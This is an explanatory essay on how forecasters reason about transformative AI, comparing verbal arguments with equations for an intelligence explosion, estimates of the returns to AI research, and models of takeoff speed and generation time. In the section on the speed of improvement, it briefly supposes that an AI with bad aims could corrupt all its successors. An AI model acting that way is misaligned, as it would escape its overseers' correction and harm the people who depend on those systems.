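# Quantitative and verbal reasoning about the trajectory of transformative AI

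## Two ways of reasoning about the future of AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. No AI system has done so yet, so forecasts of when one will, and of what would follow, rest on indirect evidence. Forecasters argue in two ways. Verbal reasoning uses ordinary language to argue from premises, analogies or scenarios, without equations or fitted numbers. Quantitative reasoning uses equations, calibrated models, fitted trends or explicit probabilities. Both have been used for decades. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good used a few lines of prose to describe an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. Twenty years later the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff expressed a similar idea in equations. People still disagree about which kind of reasoning to rely on, and the economist Tyler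 Cowen has responded to warnings of an AI catastrophe by asking for a mathematical model.

### What the forecasts are about

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky listed developments that would probably meet it. One is AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing some epoch-making technology. Another is AI that could do, at a similar cost, the work behind most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. The list also includes surveillance, autonomous weapons or any other AI-centred technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition. Artificial general intelligence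 (AGI) usually means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a person can, and superintelligence means one that far exceeds people in virtually every domain. Transformative AI does not require a humanlike mind, and it could fall short of both AGI and superintelligence but still cause a transition on this scale through a few important fields.

Economists have instead proposed a numerical threshold for transformative AI. According to the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal use the term in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* to mean AI that raises the growth of total-factor productivity (the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines do not explain) to at least three to five times its historical average. A statistician could check whether AI had met that threshold, but not whether its effects were "comparable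 to the Industrial Revolution". However, the threshold would miss some of what Karnofsky had in mind. A government that used AI surveillance to make dissent impossible might transform its society without changing productivity. The looser wording is also easy to misread, and Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. Business consultants also call AI transformative but mean far less by it, so *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes ordinary transformative AI from "radically transformative" AI, which would bring change on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

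The trajectory of transformative AI covers when it arrives, how fast it improves afterwards, and what it does to the economy and to human safety. Forecasters who seem to disagree are sometimes predicting different parts of that trajectory. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND drafted largely by language models and checked by its human authors, distinguishes when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when its effects on work, productivity or national security become measurable. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

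The speed of improvement after arrival directly affects safety. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) argues that if AI rapidly improved AI, the processes that create risk would probably speed up more than those that reduce it, such as safety research and public deliberation. A single AI with bad aims could corrupt all its successors. Capabilities would also jump further between releases, so society would lose the chance to learn from the harm that moderately capable systems cause. A developer with a lead of a few months might end up far ahead in capability.

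### Arguments in words, arguments in numbers

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion starts from the premise that designing machines is intellectual work, and concludes that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design better machines. An argument by analogy starts from a past case. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing, and AI might take as long to show up in the economy. Sarma and colleagues report this comparison, along with the reply that software spreads almost instantly and that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Both facts are solid, but neither shows which past technology AI resembles. A scenario narrates the events of one possible future in order. The best known is *AI 2027*, published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, which runs from the AI of that spring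 to systems that automate AI research. Writing a scenario forces an author to commit to a sequence of events, but describing the sequence vividly doesn't make it more likely.

Some quantitative reasoning about AI uses equations without data. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* describes a model in which the roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that computer speed rises exponentially with the world's stock of knowledge. If unaided humans add to knowledge at a steady rate, computers improve exponentially, roughly as they had before. If the computers do the research themselves, their speed goes to infinity at a finite date. Moravec then judged the starting assumption far too optimistic and tried several weaker ones, which also led to infinity. These calculations show what the assumptions imply but are not evidence that the assumptions hold.

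In a calibrated model, the numbers come from measurements wherever measurements exist. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI "takeoff" combines the falling cost of hardware, gains in training efficiency, and the rate at which AI can replace human researchers. Under a wide range of settings, it gives a gap of perhaps a few years, rather than decades, between AI that slightly speeds up research and AI that can replace researchers altogether.

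A forecaster can fit a trend to data and extend it without a theory of what causes it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, includes a very simple example. Leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year in late 2025, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that pace, their revenue would reach $100 trillion a year, most of the world's output, around the end of 2031.

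Judged probabilities are numbers that people supply directly. In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and the same chance that all labour would be automated by 2116. Part of that gap reflects the difference between ability and adoption, but Sarma and colleagues treat it as a sign that the framing of a question strongly affects the answer.

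Most forecasts mix these methods. Karnofsky's 10 per cent estimate rested mainly on long conversations with a few researchers about which technical problems remained. The AI Futures Project starts with a fitted trend in AI time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. The project feeds this trend into a model of automated research in which data support only some of the parameters and "the rest are intuitive guesses". The forecasters then adjust the result. In December 2025 Eli Lifland moved the model's median date from late 2030 to mid 2032 to allow for undiscovered mistakes and for shortages of training data that the model leaves out. Kokotajlo mostly deferred to the model but gave some weight to his intuition that the dates should be earlier. They therefore adjusted the same model's result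 in opposite directions, which readers could not tell from the final dates alone.

### A vocabulary for growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage every year. The time it takes to double, called its doubling time, is then constant. It is about 70 years at 1 per cent a year and about 14 years at 5 per cent. Growth is super-exponential when the percentage keeps rising, so that the doubling time shrinks. If the doubling time shrinks fast enough, the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. This is called singular growth, and hyperbolic growth is the best-known kind. The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and double in the first year.

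| Years needed to reach | Exponential: every doubling takes 1 year | Super-exponential: doublings take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … years | Hyperbolic: each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.83 | 1.75 |
| about 1,000 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.998 |
| about 1,000,000 | 20 | 3.60 | just under 2 |
| infinity | never | never | 2 |

The two faster quantities reach each value up to 8 within about a month of each other. Someone with data from that stretch alone could hardly tell them apart, yet one becomes infinite at year 2 while the other keeps growing forever. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. The usual view is that a singular model may describe part of the path well but must stop applying before the date when it reaches infinity.

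A model's functional form is the shape of its equation, which the modeller chooses before putting in any numbers. Its parameters are the numbers, which someone must measure or guess. Solomonoff's model shows the difference. It describes a research community of humans and machines that grows with the money spent on AI and with the computing power each dollar buys. That power doubles every four years at first, and faster as the community grows. With spending set at 1, Sandberg finds that the community becomes infinite less than 5 years after machines come close to human ability. At a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and at a hundredth a little over 21. Spending is a parameter, and changing it moves the date, but the functional form makes the community become infinite eventually at any spending above zero.

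Recent models of AI improving AI usually make the speed of improvement depend on capability raised to some power. With that form, every super-exponential path is also singular, so growth like that in the table's middle column cannot occur. A modeller who takes the form for granted may dismiss such growth as too special a case to consider, but Ord remarks that this conclusion would then come mostly from the assumption.

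An elasticity is a ratio between two percentage changes. If 10 per cent more researchers make 4 per cent more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.4. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input, such as labour, can replace another, such as computing power. For taxis and taxi drivers it is close to zero, since a second driver is little use without a second car. Two brands of petrol replace each other almost perfectly, so their elasticity is very high. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, a fixed supply of one input eventually limits output, however much of the other there is.

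Extrapolation means applying a relation beyond the range of the observed data. The revenue forecast is an extreme case because it extends a trend to 5,000 times the highest AI revenue on record when the forecasters made it. The forecasters admit there is "something silly" about this, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off. They still give it some weight because AI could in principle do every kind of work.

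World population is the standard warning against extrapolating trends. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published an equation in which population became infinite in November 2026. A hyperbola had seemed to fit most of human history well, and there was a mechanism behind it, since more people produced more inventions, which in turn fed more people. But Alexander (2019) recounts in *1960* that population growth slowed in the 1960s, and Sandberg notes that the curve has not fitted since 1970.

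### What models are for

Sandberg argues that models are worth building even though they can fail like that, because "they force us to show our assumptions". He adds that a model's predictions may matter less than what we can learn from it about how outcomes change when the assumptions do. For example, readers can doubt both the 5 and the 21 years from Solomonoff's equation and still learn from comparing them, since a hundredfold cut in spending delays the explosion by about 17 years. Someone arguing in prose could say that less money means a later date, but couldn't tell whether the delay would be two years or four hundred.

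The AI Futures Project defends its own modelling on similar grounds. Its members say they would weigh trends and arguments against each other anyway, and a model lets them do so openly, "as opposed to implicitly and all in our head". Readers who disagree with a guess can replace it on the project's website and see how the forecast dates change. The project's members also say modelling helped them see which arguments deserved the most attention.

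Sandberg was following the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, who made a more modest claim for such models. In the Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Socio-technological Singularity*, Heylighen called them "metaphors, proposed to stimulate reflection" and thought it pointless to debate whether a singularity would come in 2029 or 2035. The date depends on the variable and the range of data a modeller picks, and some choices give no date. Heylighen's line through the population figures reached infinity around 2035, nine years after von Foerster's. On this view, the method can still draw attention to a period in which the way things change may itself change.

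The general worry about quantitative forecasts is that a precise output can hide guessed inputs. Sandberg's review gives the example of Gerald Hawkins's "mindstep" equation, which dates the great shifts in human thought. Its constants are 30,629 and 98,048 and its dates converge on 2053, but it is based on five data points. Sandberg also suspects that people who already expect a singularity are more likely to try curves that have one, which would bias the results. In a later summary, *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, Sandberg (2011) calls the usefulness of dates from such fits "debatable".

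Careful calibration reduces this problem without removing it. Davidson's model draws on real trends in hardware and training, but Sarma and colleagues find that its output depends most on how fast and how far AI can automate research tasks, which nobody knows well. Anyone who opens the model can find and change its guesses about automation, but people who hear only the resulting date will probably assume that it came from the measured inputs.

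## The intelligence explosion as an argument and as an equation

Good started from the premise that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design better machines. He concluded directly from this that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and that it would leave human intelligence far behind.

The premises do not support the word "unquestionably". As Ord points out, the argument relies on each new machine designing another. Progress could slow down even if each machine improved on the one before, because each redesign might take longer or add less. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote Good's sentence and object that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the feedback runs into a bottleneck.

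### Three futures from the same premises

A short equation shows how much the argument leaves open. Let A stand for the capability of AI, and suppose that the speed of improvement depends on a power of capability (the usual form, though Ord questions it):

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the rate at which A rises, k sets the scale, and the exponent p describes how strongly capability feeds back into progress. Any p above zero satisfies Good's premises, because more capable machines then make faster progress. With k = 1 and A = 1 at the start, the solution is (1 + t/2)² for p = 0.5, e^t for p = 1, and 1/(1 − t/2)² for p = 1.5.

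| Time t | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

With p = 0.5, AI keeps improving forever, but by time 2 its percentage growth rate has fallen to half its starting value, and few people would call that an explosion. With p = 1, growth is exponential, and the percentage growth rate rises only if p is greater than 1. When Good says there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, he is in effect claiming that p is greater than 1, but the passage gives no reason to believe this.

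### What determines the exponent

Recent models derive p from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress in the whole economy:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ allows for researchers repeating each other's work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of discovery by only 68 per cent. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of A halves the percentage growth that a given number of researchers can achieve. If β is above zero and the number of researchers is constant, growth keeps slowing. In Jones's account, technology has grown exponentially because the number of researchers has too.

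Now suppose that AI does all the research, and let A measure how efficiently AI software uses computing power. A fixed stock of chips, C, can then run a number of AI researchers proportional to A, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the earlier power law with p = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of A doubles the research workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of the remaining ideas divides it by 2^β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently, if r = λ/β is above 1. The ratio r, called the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

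Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the threshold with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, after which the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second and third doublings instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, the three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into 8 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the long-run value of r is about 0.6 in the first and 1.7 in the second.

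Even if r is below the threshold and progress eventually fizzles, the first year could be very fast. People arguing about whether there will be an explosion can easily overlook this. Eth and Davidson suppose that software is doubling every month when AI takes over the research. With r = 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. With r = 3, the next three take 19, 12 and 8 days, and the model reaches infinity in under three months.

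The equation is also narrower than Good's argument. Good wrote about machines becoming more intelligent, whereas the equation describes them becoming cheaper to run and so more numerous. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives efficiency and capability separate returns, both of which must exceed 1 for an intelligence explosion.

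### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r before research is automated, because r relates software progress to research effort regardless of who does the research. Eth and Davidson started from work by the research group Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. For image recognition, the estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems.

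Eth and Davidson then adjusted for what these figures leave out. Improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools, might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, as opposed to cheaper versions of old ones, might double it again. This led them to a best guess of about 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2, because past software progress took place while computing power was growing rapidly, and computing power would stay fixed in a software intelligence explosion. The estimate for image recognition comes from data, but the adjustments are mostly judgement, and they are large enough to change whether r is above or below 1.

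Ho and Whitfill made new estimates for Epoch AI later in 2025, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They first used the number of published papers as a proxy for research input in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. This gave central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90 per cent interval for language models was about 1.1 to 3.2, entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields, roughly 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, included the threshold.

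Papers are a crude measure of what happens inside an AI company, so Ho and Whitfill also tried a proxy that combines staff and computing power at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. They assumed that software efficiency had grown at a steady percentage rate. In Jones's equation, steady growth requires the effect of rising research input to cancel the effect of harder ideas exactly. It follows that r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Their figures, as continuous annual rates, were:

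- 1.1 for software efficiency, which means that it tripled every year;
- 1.3 for spending on computing power, or a factor of about 3.7 a year;
- 0.85 for staff, or a factor of about 2.3 a year.

To combine the last two, Ho and Whitfill needed to know how much each contributes to research. Economists often infer this from spending, on the theory that in a competitive market an input's share of the budget matches its contribution. In 2024 OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on computing power for research, which puts computing power's share at 59 per cent. Counting only research staff, and including their equity and a broader set of research costs, raised it to about 75 per cent. They took the average, 0.67. Research input therefore grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15, and r is 1.1 / 1.15, or about 0.96.

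That is almost exactly at the threshold, but it still assumes that after automation research input would grow in step with the number of AI researchers. If computing power for experiments stayed fixed, it might not. Ho and Whitfill's baseline for this case is a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics in which each input is raised to the power of its share:

research input = K^0.67 × L^0.33

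where K is computing power for experiments and L is research labour. More labour always helps in this formula, but with K fixed, 1 per cent more labour adds only 0.33 per cent to research input. The condition for an explosion becomes 0.33 × r > 1, so r would have to exceed 3. Equivalently, every estimate of r falls to a third of its value. Under less forgiving formulas, a shortage of computing power can rule out an explosion whatever r is, as Whitfill and Wu show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

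| Estimate | r | After allowing for fixed computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, best guess | 1 to 4 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Ho and Whitfill, papers in three fields | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, staff and computing power at OpenAI | 0.96 | 0.32 |

The two allowances for fixed computing power matter more than the differences between data sets. Eth and Davidson roughly halved their range because they expected AI researchers to find ways around the shortage, for example by learning more from small experiments. Ho and Whitfill divided by three, based on a formula they chose as a baseline and a share taken from one company's budget. Neither pair had observed AI research with a fixed stock of chips.

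### Weak data and a borrowed equation

Ho and Whitfill point out several weaknesses in their own estimates. Counting papers within a field misses ideas from outside it. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses "residual connections" that owe much to work in computer vision. Counting OpenAI's staff and chips is also incomplete, because the company draws on academic research. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the estimated growth of research input and raise the estimate of r. For output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for software efficiency, not the year-by-year series they wanted, and reasoning models may have broken the steady trend they assumed.

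Some of the fitted exponents are implausible too. Averaged over the three fields, the estimates from papers are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Taken literally, this λ means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace of progress by 2.6, whereas with duplicated effort the pace would less than double. Ho and Whitfill hope that the ratio r is more reliable than either exponent alone.

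That hope does not cover every use of the numbers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Eth, Davidson and Geoffrey Hinton, 2026) uses the averages to calculate how fast an explosion would be. With λ − β = 0.39, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76 per cent as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, AI progress becomes ten times faster within about 17 months. But this result depends on the difference between λ and β, not on their ratio. Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged and makes λ a believable 0.7, yet the tenfold speed-up then takes about 32 months. If the original calculation continues past the point where Chan and colleagues stopped, it reaches infinity at about 19 months. They warn that the model breaks down in this limit.

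Ho and Whitfill object more fundamentally to the equation itself. Jones wrote it for an economy in which the number of researchers and their output grow by a few per cent a year, but in a software intelligence explosion the workforce would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that an unlimited supply of researchers would produce unlimited progress almost immediately. In practice, experiments take time to run, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. It is also unclear how the equation should count intelligence. Making researchers twice as clever might help far more than doubling their number, which would raise r. But if output should be measured as intelligence rather than efficiency, it has probably grown more slowly, which would lower r.

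For the whole economy, the equation's original setting, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4, which makes r about 0.3. Estimates for AI software drawn from papers are four to six times higher. Software may be an easier field, but the gap also shows that r varies between fields, and it might not stay constant as AI improved. Eth and Davidson defend the equation by pointing to transistors and solar panels, where steady doublings of experience brought steady falls in cost over several orders of magnitude. They still list the choice of functional form among the assumptions most likely to overturn their analysis.

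Ho and Whitfill conclude that better statistical analysis of existing data would add little, and that researchers should run experiments. One experiment would vary algorithms and training data separately, to learn how much of the progress credited to software comes from better data. Another would randomly assign different computing budgets to researchers and compare how many improvements they find. A third would test whether algorithms discovered in small training runs still work in large ones. Outsiders would find the third hard to run, because testing at the largest scale takes as much computing power as a frontier training run.

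New observational evidence has since pushed the estimates both ways. In a 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI, Ho guessed that software efficiency grows about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Earlier estimates of r had assumed threefold growth. In the OpenAI calculation, tenfold growth would raise r from 0.96 to 2.0, which falls to about 0.7 after the cut for fixed computing power. But Ho also reported evidence that much of the measured gain came from a few innovations that help more as training runs get larger. In one experiment, the transformer's advantage over an older design grew from 6-fold to 26-fold when training used 30 times as much computing power. If computing power stayed fixed, gains of that kind would largely stop. Ho could not quantify this effect, but came to think an explosion was less likely than before, though still possible.

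Cunningham and colleagues use a different approach that does not require research to be fully automated. They calculate that acceleration can sustain itself only if each one-point rise in an index of AI capabilities raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and add that the figure has been rising. The estimate suggests that the feedback Good described already exists but is still too weak to sustain acceleration on its own.

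### Thorstad's case in words

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) reaches a sceptical conclusion without estimating r. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines can have general intelligence and may approach the human level, but disputes the assumption that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad argues that this claim is extraordinary, so its advocates have to supply strong evidence for it, and showing that it is possible is not enough.

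Much of the case against an intelligence explosion rests on ideas getting harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty new US-approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. The research effort needed to keep chips improving at the pace of Moore's law, a doubling about every two years, rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Replacing human researchers with AI would not remove the difficulty, because it lies in the problems themselves. Even slowly diminishing returns, compounded over many rounds of self-improvement, would greatly slow progress.

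Thorstad adds that one bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If the steps that take up nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time become instantaneous, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. Physical limits will also close off some routes to improvement, as they have begun to do for chips. Finally, intelligence may not grow in proportion to the quantities engineers have been improving. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance.

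Thorstad then turns to two well-known defences of the intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, citing Alan Turing, whose modest advantage over the average person led to the computer. Thorstad replies that one example from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement.

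In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom uses an equation in which the rate of improvement equals "optimisation power" (the design effort applied) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard the system is to improve). If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is only exponential. Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, which makes p equal to 2 in the power law. His evidence was that computing capacity had doubled about every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant, since research on chips had grown eighteenfold. The equation stated Bostrom's assumption precisely, but Thorstad found the mistake by checking the historical evidence for it.

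In one sense, writers had already identified the crux in prose. Thorstad's worry that ideas get harder to find corresponds to β. A decade earlier, Yudkowsky had opened *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with Good's passage and recast it as a question about the growth rates produced by "cognitive reinvestment", which is close to asking whether r exceeds 1.

However, the verbal argument about compounding leaves out the growth of the research workforce. In Eth and Davidson's explosive example, the number of papers needed for a doubling rises by half each time, so after ten doublings it is 58 times higher, but there are 1,024 times as many AI researchers. Diminishing returns stop an explosion only if they outpace the growth of the workforce, and a phrase like "heavy drag" is too imprecise to show whether they do. Chips are Thorstad's own example of declining research productivity, yet their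 capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while research effort doubled about four times. That implies an r of around 5, far above the threshold of 1. The figure overstates what labour alone could achieve, because the effort included equipment as well as people, but it shows that r can be well above 1 even when ideas become much harder to find.

Thorstad's point about disproportionate gains is harder for the modellers to answer. The step L = CA holds if A measures how efficiently an AI runs, since halving the compute each copy needs doubles the number of copies. For gains in intelligence, the step assumes that doubling training efficiency is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers, which Chan and colleagues themselves call "potentially questionable". Both sides also accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Thorstad's hypothesis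 depends most on whether AI would improve tenfold or a millionfold before then, and a model with a constant r cannot be used to estimate this.

### Gradual and abrupt versions of one model

People who expected an intelligence explosion also disagreed about how it would begin. Yudkowsky and Bostrom described a fairly sudden change once AI could improve itself. The AI researcher Paul Christiano expected very fast but continuous progress, because AI that greatly speeds up research would come after AI that speeds it up a little. For years the two sides argued mostly in prose. Martin's *Modelling Continuous Progress* (2020) puts both views into one equation by modifying Bostrom's:

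dI/dt = cI + s·f(I)·I²

Here I is the system's intelligence. The first term is the contribution of human engineers, which alone produces exponential growth. The second is self-improvement, with overall strength s. The new factor is f(I), the fraction of its intelligence that the system can usefully apply to improving itself. It follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, centred on the level of intelligence that Martin identifies with AGI. The parameter d sets how steep the curve is. If d is infinite, f jumps from 0 to 1 at AGI, as in Bostrom's scenario. If d is small, the system begins to contribute long before AGI, as in Christiano's.

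When Martin varied only d, gradual progress reached AGI earlier because partial self-improvement speeds up the approach. In one comparison, AGI arrived at time 1.5 with d = 0.5 but after time 2 with an abrupt jump. Christiano had already argued in words that a "slow takeoff" would bring large effects sooner, which sounds paradoxical without the curves.

Martin also tested Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Martin scaled the model so that output initially doubles every 23 years, and called this link to the real economy an "irresponsible assumption". With strong self-improvement (s = 5) and a gradual transition, output doubled in about nine years, then four, then one. With an abrupt transition, the doubling time fell from 23 years to about one, with no doublings of intermediate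 length. Even the gradual curves became very steep soon after AGI, so most of the warning would come before AGI.

One commenter objected that the real disagreement was about whether a single project would pull ahead of the rest. Martin replied that this depends largely on the shape of the growth curve, since a lead of a few months matters much more when growth is steep. The equation models only one system, so it can't be used to test that reply.

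It also could not test whether an explosion would happen at all, because Martin kept Bostrom's assumption that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, which produces the I² term. With constant recalcitrance, the equation would become dI/dt = c + s·f(I)·I. AI could still move gradually or abruptly into a new mode of growth, but that growth would be exponential and would never reach infinity.

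## How long each round of improvement takes

In the power law dA/dt = kA^p, any p above 1 makes AI capability A grow super-exponentially and become infinite at a finite date. Ord's August 2026 paper shows that, with a slightly different formula, capability can outgrow every exponential without ever becoming infinite. Once a model includes the time each round of improvement takes, capability can become infinite only if that time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

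### Faster than exponential, never infinite

Under a power law, every doubling of A multiplies the percentage growth rate by the same number, 2^(p−1). If p is even slightly above 1, the doubling times therefore shrink by a constant factor, and infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. With p = 1.01, each doubling takes 99.3 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, A becomes infinite after about 145 years.

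Ord's counterexample is

dA/dt = A log A

Here the percentage growth rate is log A, so each doubling of A adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. The doubling times shrink roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of that series has no limit, so capability is finite on every date, even though it grows far faster than any exponential. If capability rises from 10 to 100 in one year, it reaches 10,000 a year later, then 100 million and then 10^16 in the following two years.

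A single condition covers both cases. Suppose that dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. Raising capability by a small amount dA takes a time dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from the starting level A₀ to infinity

Growth is singular if and only if this integral is finite. The table applies this condition to four growth laws, starting from A = 2.72 so that log A is 1.

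| dA/dt | Time to reach a million | Time to reach 10^100 | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.8 | 229 | never |
| A log A | 2.6 | 5.4 | never |
| A (log A)² | 0.93 | 0.996 | 1 |
| A² | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

A small change in the growth rate can determine whether growth is singular. If A grows at a rate of A log A log(log A), it does not reach infinity in finite time, but raising log(log A) to any power above 1 produces a singularity.

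Ord suggests that A log A might arise, for example, if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number because they learn a little from each other. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defended the same formula on the same grounds in 2003, partly because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. But Ord concedes that the formula would not hold if researchers duplicated a little work or if ideas got slightly harder to find. He would have treated it as a footnote if he had not also looked at how long the rounds take.

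### Finitely many rounds

A company trains a model, the model helps with research, and the research goes into the next model. Ord compares this with the howl of a microphone placed too near its loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are so short that a continuous equation describes the howl well, but in AI research a step could last months or years.

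If capability A grows continuously at a rate of A², it goes from 1 to infinity in one unit of time. If improvement instead happens in rounds of that length, each adding A² to A, capability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. It has reached only 2 when the continuous version becomes infinite. It never becomes infinite itself, because each round adds a finite amount and only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. A steeper growth law would make the numbers larger but would not change this.

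Ord calls the length of a round the "generation time", a term biologists use for populations and physicists use for nuclear chain reactions. A singularity is impossible if the generation time is fixed, or if it falls but never drops below some minimum.

That leaves the case in which the rounds shrink towards zero. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of the rounds, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on be the gains. Ord proves that capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

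- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

If the lengths of the rounds have no finite total, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date, and they add only a finite amount of capability. If the gains have a finite total, capability stays below a fixed level however many rounds there are. If the lengths have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish by some date and together carry capability past every level.

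The curve can become vertical even if every round adds the same gain of 1, or if the gains shrink from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 and so on. This happens when the curve's rise divided by its run goes to infinity, and Ord argues that it can happen in a finite time only if the run, which is the length of each round, shrinks.

For infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time, which would be a singularity, the rounds have to shorten fast enough. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, about 12,000 of them fit into the first decade, but their total length grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If they take 1 year, then 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, infinitely many fit into 20 months. A verbal argument that AI will keep shortening its own development cycle is compatible with either outcome.

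Shrinking doubling times are not enough for a singularity either. In the example that went from 1 to 3,263,442, suppose each round takes a year. Capability rises 1,807-fold in the fifth year, doubling every 34 days on average. In the sixth year it doubles every 17 days. The doubling time approaches zero, but a singularity is impossible because each round still takes a year.

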